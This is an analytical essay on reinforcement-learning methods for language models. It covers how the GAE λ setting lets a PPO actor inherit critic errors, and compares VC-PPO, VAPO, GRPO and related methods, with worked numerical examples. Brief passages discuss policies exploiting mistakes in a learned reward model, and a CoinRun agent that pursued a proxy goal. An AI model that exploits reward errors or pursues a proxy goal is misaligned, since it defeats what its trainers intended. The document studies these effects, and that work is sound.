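But the reward model had learned to score a response only at its last token. On unfinished text, it tended to give lower scores the earlier the text broke off. A critic should predict the average final reward from each point, which need not be low for an incomplete answer. With the reward model as critic, predictions rose as a response went on, regardless of its content. Each rise is a positive TD residual, and GAE adds these residuals up. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found a stronger positive bias for earlier tokens.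 In their account, this made the actor favor early tokens and so write shorter responses.

The last step of that account is incomplete, because long answers also have early tokens. If every possible token at a given position gets the same extra advantage, the extra is a baseline error and drops out of the expected gradient. The critic's error can shorten answers only if it adds more advantage to tokens that bring the end closer than to tokens that delay it.

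### Why stopping looked better

The inherited error supplies the missing step, since a critic that underrates every unfinished state favors actions that end the episode. If the model continues for $n$ more states, and the critic underrates each of them by $c$, the estimate for continuing contains

$$B = -c\left(1-\lambda^n\right)$$

At λ = 0.95, half of this penalty applies after 14 tokens and nearly all of it after 100.

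In practice, a model more often chooses between wrapping up and checking its work. Suppose wrapping up takes 40 more tokens and gives a correct answer half the time, for an average reward of 0. Checking takes 1,000 more tokens and raises the success rate to 80%, for an average reward of 0.6. The critic underrates nearly finished text by 0.2 and text that is still in progress by 1.0. Before subtracting the baseline, the average estimates are:

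| | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap up | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Check | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.03 | 0.60 |

The actor learns to wrap up rather than check at every setting except λ = 1, even though checking is much better. The numbers are invented, but the error is in the direction that Yuan and colleagues describe.

In this run, the critic gave high ratings to text that looked complete, and the actor learned to complete its text sooner. The two would have favored the same outcome, but both departed from what the verifier rewarded.

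The critic could have recovered by learning from the final rewards of long answers. But its lambda was also 0.95, so the final reward had a weight of 0.006 in the target for a state 100 tokens before the end, and almost none 1,000 tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues call this reward signal decay. The rest of the target came from the critic's own predictions, which were too low. As answers got shorter, the critic also had fewer long ones to learn from.

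### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues called their repaired method Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Its first change, value pretraining, corrects the critic before the actor learns from it. The starting model is held fixed while it generates responses, and the critic trains on their actual final rewards. With this step added, the model's answers no longer collapsed in length. The verifier had stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the initial critic caused the problem. If the actor was inheriting the critic's errors, an actor lambda of 1 should also have prevented the collapse, even with the reward model as critic, but the reported runs don't test this.

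The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suggest that the critic had begun to overfit by 150 steps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that pretraining the critic also improved the final performance of an image generator trained with PPO.

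The other change, Decoupled-GAE, gives the actor and critic separate lambdas, as DNA did on Atari, but sets the critic lambda to 1. A reward that arrives once, at the end of a response, doesn't accumulate noise as a game score does. Yuan and colleagues also argue that noise harms a critic's regression less than it harms a policy gradient, so they kept the actor lambda below 1.

The table shows their results with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@32 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA is a set of science questions, and Codeforces is a set of programming problems. The last four rows come from a separate test of the actor lambda, with the critic lambda fixed at 1.

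| | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | GPQA pass@1 | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO without Decoupled-GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Actor lambda 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Actor lambda 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Actor lambda 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Actor lambda 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

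The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher figure comes from a run with a 16,000-token limit. The like-for-like improvement is from 5.6 to 41.9.

### What the ablation leaves out

The row "without Decoupled-GAE" matches the row for an actor lambda of 1.0 in every column except Codeforces. The most likely explanation is that both lambdas were 1 in the run without Decoupled-GAE. If so, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 measures the harm from raising the actor lambda. It doesn't measure the effect of the critic lambda, so the row can't show what happens when a pretrained critic goes back to learning from its own predictions, even though removing Decoupled-GAE should test this.

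The VC-PPO row likewise matches the row for 0.99 almost exactly, although the description of the experiment gives 0.95 as the standard actor lambda. No row lowers only the critic lambda while keeping the pretrained critic and the actor lambda. According to the text, removing value pretraining from VC-PPO hurt performance, but the table has no row for that.

### The cost of λ = 1

An actor lambda of 1 removes the inherited error completely, but it gave the worst AIME result of the four settings, 12.5 points below 0.99. The critic had already been pretrained and was learning from full returns, so it may have had little harmful error left. Removing that error would then have helped the actor less than the added noise hurt it. At λ = 1, a correct answer tends to reinforce its bad steps along with its good ones, and separating them takes many more answers.

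Raising λ from 0.99 to 1 has a large effect on long answers. For the first token of a 4,000-token answer, the weight of the final reward is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at λ = 0.99 and 1 at λ = 1. At 0.99, the actor learned most of a long answer from the critic's predictions alone. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) describes existing methods as using a λ very close to 1 and proposes λ = 0 instead, but on long answers even 0.99 gives the final reward almost no weight for early tokens.

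The test in VC-PPO compared almost complete reliance on the critic with none. *Le Critique* (2026) tried an intermediate λ of 0.999888, chosen so that the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On a set of reasoning tasks, averaged over two runs, this value clearly beat λ = 1. *Le Critique* warns that a coarse search can easily miss this narrow range.

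The result may partly reflect training speed. Yuan and colleagues recommend a lower actor lambda because it makes training converge faster on a limited budget, so λ = 1 might have caught up with more training. Qi and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a much smaller model on 1,460 problems. A fixed actor lambda of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and then declined. With λ = 1, training was slower and accuracy didn't decline.

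AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and the table in VC-PPO has no error bars. The 0.6-point difference between lambda values of 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to interpret. The 12.5-point loss is harder to attribute to chance, but other researchers would need to replicate it before we could rely on its size.

### Can an arbitrary critic be harmless?

Yuan and colleagues also claim that using an arbitrary value function in the advantage estimate adds no bias to the policy gradient. If that were true, the actor could never inherit a critic error. Their derivation rewrites GAE as

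$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{h=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{h-1}G_{t:t+h} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t-1}G_{t:T} \;-\; \bar V(s_t)$$

where $\bar V$ is the critic and $T$ is the end of the response. Each $G_{t:t+h}$ is a multi-step return, made up of $h$ real rewards and, if the response hasn't ended, the prediction $\bar V(s_{t+h})$. They then drop $-\bar V(s_t)$, which is a baseline, and conclude that the choice of critic makes no difference.

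That step removes the critic's predictions from only one place. The multi-step returns still contain them whenever λ is below 1, and the errors in those remaining predictions are the ones the actor inherits. The failed run is a counterexample, since the paper attributes the collapse to the initial critic.

The advantage formula contains the critic's predictions but not the λ used to train the critic, so two critics that make the same predictions affect the actor in the same way, however they were trained. Decoupled-GAE therefore adds no bias beyond what the critic's errors cause.

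### A λ for every length

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, published the following month by the same ByteDance group, keep both repairs and set the actor lambda separately for each response. For a response of $l$ tokens,

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weights that GAE puts on successive residuals, 1, λ, λ² and so on, add up to about 1/(1 − λ). The formula makes this sum equal to $\alpha l$, a constant fraction of the response length $l$. *VAPO* uses α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.99875 for one of 16,000.

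The weight of the final reward at the first token is $\lambda^{l-1}$. Since $\ln(1-x)$ is close to $-x$ when $x$ is small,

$$\lambda^{l-1} \approx \left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

The length cancels out, so α alone sets how much of the final reward reaches the start of a long answer. The remaining weight, $1-e^{-1/\alpha}$, goes to the critic's later predictions.

| α | λ at 4,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token | At the middle token |
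|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9975 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.99875 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.99938 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.99983 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

*VAPO* argues for the formula on the grounds that a fixed λ of 0.95 passes little of the final reward back to early tokens. Yet with the paper's own α, the reward's weight at the first token is two billionths at any answer length, and it exceeds 0.13 only in about the last tenth of the answer. The formula makes the actor rely on the critic equally in long and short answers, but at this α the reliance is still almost total for most of the answer. For answers under 400 tokens, the formula sets λ below 0.95, and for those under 20 tokens it makes λ negative.

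In the two-path example, where the critic overrates all of path B by 0.5, the actor makes the right choice only if the final reward has a weight above 0.6 at the fork. That requires an α of about 2 or more, higher than any value in the table.

Setting λ by response length can also bias the advantages, even with a perfect critic. With a fixed λ, a perfect critic gives unbiased advantages because each later residual averages to zero. When λ depends on the length of the finished response, the weight on a residual depends on what happened after it. Suppose an action leaves a 50% chance of a correct answer, and the outcome becomes certain 50 tokens later. Correct answers end up 1,000 tokens long, and wrong ones 4,000. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the residuals at that point are 0.5 and −0.5. At α = 0.05 their weights are 0.36 and 0.78, so the weighted residuals average −0.10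 instead of zero. An equally good action that led to answers of the same length either way would get an advantage 0.10 higher. Final scores don't show how much this bias matters in practice.

### VAPO's results

*VAPO* trained Qwen2.5 32B without any fine-tuning examples and reached about 60% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Three runs each peaked at 60% or 61%. *VAPO* made four changes to PPO in addition to those to the critic and λ, and the ablation removed all the changes, one at a time.

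| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without sampling several answers per problem | 55 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without the wider upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without Decoupled-GAE | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The seven losses add up to 123 points, while the whole gain over PPO is 55, so the changes clearly depend on one another.

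Removing value pretraining brought back the collapse, even though the critic still learned from full returns. *VAPO* reports that the model in the PPO run ended up answering directly, with no reasoning. Apparently the critic's estimates didn't improve fast enough to stop the actor from inheriting the reward model's mistake, and α = 0.05 gave the actor little protection in the meantime.

The row without Decoupled-GAE is more informative than its counterpart in VC-PPO. *VAPO* says that the reward signal decayed in this run, so the critic's lambda must have been below 1. The 27-point loss therefore supports training the critic on full returns, though the paper doesn't give the lambda used in this run.

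Length-adaptive λ raised the score by 15 points, presumably compared with a fixed λ of 0.95. That is much more than the 0.6-point difference between 0.95 and 0.99 in VC-PPO, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap.

### Tests by other groups

Later comparisons on smaller models found much less benefit. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at Tencent with α = 0.2 and pretrained all the critics. Length-adaptive λ averaged 38.89% over four mathematics tests, against 38.76% for λ = 1. It scored 3.5 points higher on one test and almost 4 points lower on another.

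Gong and colleagues did better, at 40.98%, by reducing the number of the critic's predictions that enter the estimate. They split each answer wherever the model chose a token with a probability below 0.2, on the theory that such tokens mark a new step in the reasoning. GAE then applies λ only at these boundaries, so the critic's errors in between have no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments give a tighter bound on the bias, but the proof assumes segments of equal length. In preliminary experiments, equal segments didn't make training more efficient, so where the estimate bootstraps seems to matter as well as how often.

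*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included VAPO among its baselines and tested it on seven mathematics tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, VAPO averaged 32.0% and ordinary PPO 34.6%; with an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 37.6% and 37.5%. These results don't isolate the effect of λ, because VAPO's other changes could have caused the differences.

They also tested whether a critic trained on final rewards can detect when an answer is improving. At nine points in each response, they sampled 128 continuations to estimate the true chance of success, then compared the changes between neighbouring points with the changes the critic predicted. An ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Many of the true changes may have been too small to matter, but in a separate test with a fixed actor,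 restricting the comparison to clearer changes raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%. So although a critic λ of 1 removes bias from the critic's targets, the critic can still fail to learn the differences that an actor with a low λ depends on.

Qi and colleagues found more benefit from length-adaptive λ. In their small-data test, α = 0.4 trained faster than λ = 1 and avoided much of the later decline seen at λ = 0.99. They saw no benefit from warming up the critic in that test. Training began with both lambdas at 1, so the actor inherited nothing from a bad initial critic. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, stopped improving in AIME accuracy after 100 steps even with length-adaptive λ and a critic lambda of 1. They got much higher accuracy by keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards and no longer rescaling the advantages in each batch.

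Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* measures how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, and ν is the variance relative to the squared length of the average estimate, then a batch of $N$ responses has an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}$$

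A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the result above $c$, which inherited error lowers. Suppose a low λ gives $c$ = 0.8 and ν = 500, while λ = 1 gives $c$ = 1 and ν = 2,000. The low λ then gives a better result with 512 responses (0.57 against 0.45) but a worse one with 8,192 (0.78 against 0.90).

The paper's measurements on a simulated running robot are consistent with this. As training went on, the average gradient drifted further from the true direction with α = 0.1, but drifted less with α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. In mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO, which has no critic, once batches reached 1,024 responses, while PPO with α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 kept up. If the same holds for VC-PPO, its 12.5-point loss at λ = 1 should shrink as the batch grows.

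## Language models trained with lambda at one or without a critic

When the actor's lambda is 1 and episodes are complete, the advantage estimate doesn't use the critic's predictions for later states. VC-PPO got its worst AIME score at this setting, but other groups training language models have had their best results with it, and some have removed the critic.

### Training on human preferences

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared four values of λ in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses scores new responses. The experiment used PPO to train Llama-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0).

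When Ahmadian and colleagues trained the same model with λ = 1 and no clipping, its responses averaged 39 tokens. For the first token of a response that long, λ = 0.95 gives the final score a weight of only 0.14, and the critic's predictions make up the rest. So even the gap between 0.95 and 1 may reflect critic error, although the paper groups both as settings that add little bias.

They also compared PPO with simpler methods. The table shows how often each model's response beat a reference response, as judged by GPT-4. Pythia is another language model of about the same size.

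| | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| λ = 1 without clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| No critic, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| No critic, other responses as baseline | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The method in the last row samples four responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the other three. The paper doesn't give the λ used for the PPO row, so we can't tell from the table how much of PPO's deficit came from inherited critic error. PPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, the shortest of any method. A critic that predicted too little reward for unfinished text could have caused this, as in the ByteDance run, but there are no measurements of the critic's predictions.

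### Why the noise might be small

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a strong starting model makes noise less of a problem. After the first token, their fine-tuned Llama put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm, which suggests the updates were small.

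Concentrated probabilities do reduce noise. A language model computes its token probabilities from a set of scores. The average squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$ with respect to those scores is

$$1-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$$

This is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Tokens that the model is nearly certain to choose therefore add little noise to the update.

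This doesn't show that λ = 1 has little downside in every kind of language-model training. A competition answer may be thousands of tokens long and contain many uncertain choices, any of which can decide whether the reward is 1 or 0. That could be why λ = 1 did better on short dialogue responses than it did in VC-PPO.

### Long reasoning with both settings at 1

λ = 1 has also worked on long answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, with γ and λ both at 1. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The critic started from the same base model as the actor, with a random output layer, so it did not begin with a reward model's bias against unfinished text.

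Each batch contained 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 answers. The actor took one optimization step per batch and the critic took twelve. Batches this large suit λ = 1, where noise is the main drawback.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* compares training at λ = 1 and λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. At λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length was unstable. The paper defines the critic's target as the full return. If the λ = 0.95 run also used that target, the difference in results came from the actor's λ alone.

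*Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek's model trained from the same base scored 47.0% and 91.6%. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* took about a tenth as many training steps, but it used different data and finished with 100 extra steps on difficult problems, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

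*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares PPO with GRPO, a method without a critic, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1.

### A group average in place of the critic

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. Every token in answer $i$ then gets the same advantage:

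$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, each up to 1,024 tokens long. If 16 of the 64 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

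GRPO and PPO at λ = 1 both credit an action with the actual final reward and subtract a baseline. Neither uses a prediction for a later state, so the expected update inherits no critic error. If a PPO critic overrates path B in the two-path example, the actor still learns to take path A, even if the critic's error persists.

GRPO's expected update still differs from the true policy gradient, for reasons unrelated to a critic. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which includes the answer's own reward. In a group of 64, this multiplies the expected gradient by 63/64. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts. For right-or-wrong rewards with a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so this doubles the gradient for a question with a 50% success rate and multiplies it by about ten at 1%.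 If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the actor learns nothing from that question.

The version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the weight it would get in a 1,000-token one. This can affect how long the model's answers become, but the effect comes from the averaging rule, not from a value prediction.

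### What the critic still does at λ = 1

In PPO at λ = 1, the critic's prediction for the current state still affects the size and noise of each update. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the critic's error is $e(s)$, the average squared advantage estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t^2 \mid s\right] = p(1-p) + e(s)^2$$

At $p$ = 0.5, a critic error of 0.5 doubles the mean squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.5. If the log-probability gradients are equally long for right and wrong answers, the actor needs about twice as many answers for an equally precise update.

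Baselines can also change which solution the actor reaches, even when they produce the same amount of noise. *Beyond variance reduction* shows this with a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, where the policy starts out choosing the worst action about 88% of the time. Raising or lowering the least noisy baseline by 0.5 adds the same amount of noise. All 15 runs with the raised baseline settled on the best action, as did all the runs that used the exact value function. Some runs with the lowered baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, and so did some with the least noisy baseline.

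The failed runs committed too early to the second-best action. A critic that underrates states might have the same effect at λ = 1.

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which makes very large changes to the policy after the actor tries a rare action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the value baseline helps this method mainly by making updates less aggressive, and that the variance of the updates remains unbounded. PPO's clipping already discourages large changes, so a poor baseline may do less harm in PPO.

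*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that critic errors matter more at λ = 1 when answers are long. Assuming neighbouring predictions differ by at most $\epsilon$, the error term in PPO's average loss for an answer of $T$ tokens can grow like $\epsilon T/2$ at λ = 1, while at lower values of λ it stays on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$.

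The advantage at λ = 1 is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The term $\epsilon T/2$ bounds how far $V(s_t)$ can drift, on average, from the critic's last prediction. If the critic's output has a fixed range, this drift can't keep growing with length. The drift is also a baseline error, so it changes the value of the loss but not the expected gradient. The critic's target at λ = 1 (the advantage plus the existing prediction) is exactly the final reward, which counts against Fatemi and colleagues' further argument that the critic's targets can become too high or too low. They report slow and unstable training at λ = 1, which a noisy baseline could cause.

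### When the rollout ends before the episode

In language-model training, rollouts usually run until the answer is complete. In games and robot control, they often stop in the middle of an episode, and PPO then bootstraps from the critic even at λ = 1.

With γ = 0.999 and a rollout of 256 steps, the critic's final prediction has a weight of 0.77 for the first action. Later actions are closer to the end of the rollout, so the average weight is 0.88. The table gives the total weight of all later predictions for the first action, if the episode hasn't finished.

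| Rollout length | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 steps | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 steps | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 4,096 steps | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

At λ = 1, the rollout length determines how much critic error the actor can inherit. In the two-path example with γ = 1, this error can reverse the actor's choice. Suppose each path takes 100 transitions and the fork is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 256-step rollout. The rollout ends partway along the path for 99 of the 256 positions. In those cases, B's estimate includes the critic's full overestimate of 0.5, so the inherited error averages 0.19 across all 256 positions. That is slightly less than the true gap of 0.2 between the paths, so the actor still prefers A. With paths of 104 transitions or more, it prefers B even at λ = 1.

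Longer rollouts would fix this without any change to the critic, though collecting them takes more memory or fewer parallel environments.

### The case for bringing critics back

A critic can help even at λ = 1, because final rewards give poor information about single steps. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem until one step supplies the key idea, after which it always succeeds. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.2, every token in a successful answer gets an advantage of 0.8, before any rescaling. The contributions from tokens after the key step cancel over many answers, but they add noise when there are only a few. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 1 after the key step, so later tokens get an advantage of zero.

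This may be why PPO has beaten GRPO in some comparisons. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Logic-RL project got clearly better accuracy from PPO with γ and λ at 1 than from GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) summarizes studies of agents that search and write reports over many steps. In those studies, PPO was more stable under noisy, long-horizon returns, GRPO needed fewer updates, and the final rewards were often similar.

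*DeepSeek-R1* questions whether a critic can judge partial answers, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In principle a critic can allow for this, since it only has to predict the average outcome over all the ways the model might continue. But early text may reveal little about the outcome. The true values would then stay close to the average success rate for the question, and a group average would be almost as good a baseline as a perfect critic.

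*VinePPO* tests whether better predictions for single steps improve training. In place of a critic, the model writes nine new continuations at each step of an answer, and the share that succeed is the value estimate. The advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it, as at λ = 0. The actor still inherits no error on average, because the sampling errors are independent and average to zero, while a critic network's error may recur every time the actor reaches a similar state. Where success is about 50% likely, the noise in this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a single final reward and an accurate baseline.

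With a 7-billion-parameter model, *VinePPO* reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third as many steps and two-thirds of the time, although each step took up to twice as long. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it needed a ninth of the steps and a third of the time. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the critic was clearly limiting PPO's performance.

The researchers measured the critic's accuracy against true success rates, which they estimated from 256 continuations per step. By the end of training, the PPO critic was within 0.05 of the true rate about 65% of the time, while the nine-sample estimates were that close 70–90% of the time. The critic's errors grew toward the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps look more like its training data. Yet it accounted for 70–90% of the variation in returns, which usually indicates a good critic. It probably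 did so largely by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help the actor choose between two next steps.

Sampling nine continuations at every step takes a lot of compute, and an agent that acts on outside software may not be able to return to an earlier state. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead averaged the predictions of two small critics, for example with 1.7 billion parameters each for an actor with 14 billion. Two critics trained on the same data made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them helped little. Each critic therefore learned from a different half of the answers to every question.

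This division matters because averaging two critics only removes errors they don't share. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the squared error by $(1+\rho)/2$, which is one half for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Liu and colleagues used only 5,000 training questions and also changed the actor's loss based on how far the critics disagreed. They report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter actor and about 3% for larger ones. Peak memory use fell by 20%. Better predictions could have made the updates less noisy at any λ, but they could have reduced inherited error only if λ was below 1.

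The 2026 methods from Qi and colleagues, Gong and colleagues, and *Le Critique* also keep the critic but limit the harm from its errors. But critics still have trouble with the comparisons that would justify a lower λ, as Wang and colleagues found.

### Mistakes in the reward

Setting λ to 1, or removing the critic, doesn't protect the actor from errors in the reward. If the reward for path B in the two-path example were wrongly set to 1.3, an actor trained at λ = 1 would learn to take B. A critic trained on those returns would learn to predict 1.3, so its predictions would be consistent with the actor's choice, though both would be wrong for the task.

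The reward model in human-feedback training is a learned network, and its mistakes enter every token's advantage estimate at full weight when γ and λ are both 1. Ahmadian and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when a model exploits such mistakes. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* uses a simple reward partly to avoid them, but a checker that looks only at the final answer still rewards a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

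## CoinRun: an actor and a critic that pursued different things

The robot, Atari and language-model experiments mostly compared scores, which don't show whether an actor and its critic favor the same outcomes. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game. An expanded version of the paper tested the critic separately from the actor and found that they favored different outcomes, even though λ was 0.95 and most of the actor's training signal came from the critic.

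### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, by the end wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent collected it reliably. Koch and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

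This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. It can happen when a proxy, here the end of the level, correlates with the reward throughout training but not in the new setting. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this differs from cases where a faulty reward model trains the actor to do the wrong thing.

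Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

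### A wall that the agent could walk through

An agent that jumps against a solid wall may have learned to reach the wall or only to move right. Koch and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities and also checked what the critic had learned.

Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but could not show whether the coin had a small effect.

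To test what the actor pursued, they made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An actor that pursued the critic's highest prediction would have stayed there, or come back after passing through the wall.

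With no exceptions in 114 cases, the agent's true rate is very probably above 97%. We can't infer from this how often a new training run would produce such an agent, and the experiment used only one value of λ. Still, the critic had clearly learned to substitute the wall for the coin, while the actor had learned to substitute a direction.

A PPO actor chooses actions without using the critic. The critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantage estimates and any layers the two networks share.

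### Most of the training signal came from the critic

The CoinRun agent trained with γ = 0.999, λ = 0.95 and rollouts of 256 steps. At these settings, the critic weight κ is 0.98 in an episode that never ends. In a level that ends when the agent gets the coin, the weights depend on how far away the coin is.

| Steps until the coin | Direct weight of the reward | Total weight of the critic's later predictions |
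|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 35 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

In a level where the agent reaches the wall after 35 steps, the actor therefore relies on the critic less than κ implies. But the critic's predictions still outweigh the reward for every action except those in roughly the last 13 steps. If relying heavily on a critic were enough to make an actor pursue what the critic rates highest, the agent should have stopped at the wall.

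### Predictions that never entered an update

The actor can inherit critic errors only from states that it reaches during training. The agent could not get past the end wall in any training level, and every end wall had a coin. The critic's predictions for states past the wall, or at a wall without a coin, therefore had no weight in any advantage estimate at any λ, and the 0.98 weight applies only to states that the agent visited.

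Rating the end wall highly was correct in the training states, because the coin was always there and an agent near the wall was about to be rewarded. A critic that recognized only the wall could have been exactly right in every training state, and the actor would then have inherited no error. Koch and colleagues don't report the real critic's error on training levels, so it is unknown whether it was that accurate. The actor may have inherited some error there, but the passable-wall test can't show how much.

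Suppose one critic detects the wall and another detects the coin, but both make the same predictions for every state in every rollout. Their TD residuals and advantage estimates are then identical, so an actor with its own network and the same random seed ends up the same whichever critic trains it. If the coin is then moved, the two critics assign the highest value to different parts of the level, and the actor can't match both. A low λ, even λ = 0, therefore can't guarantee that the actor and critic agree in states outside the training distribution.

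Setting λ to 1 stops the actor from copying the critic's errors, but it doesn't by itself make the two networks disagree. If levels finish inside the rollout, both then learn from the real rewards. In every successful training level, the agent moved right, reached the wall and got the coin, so neither network can learn from the rewards which of these mattered. The two may settle on the same substitute for the coin or on different ones.

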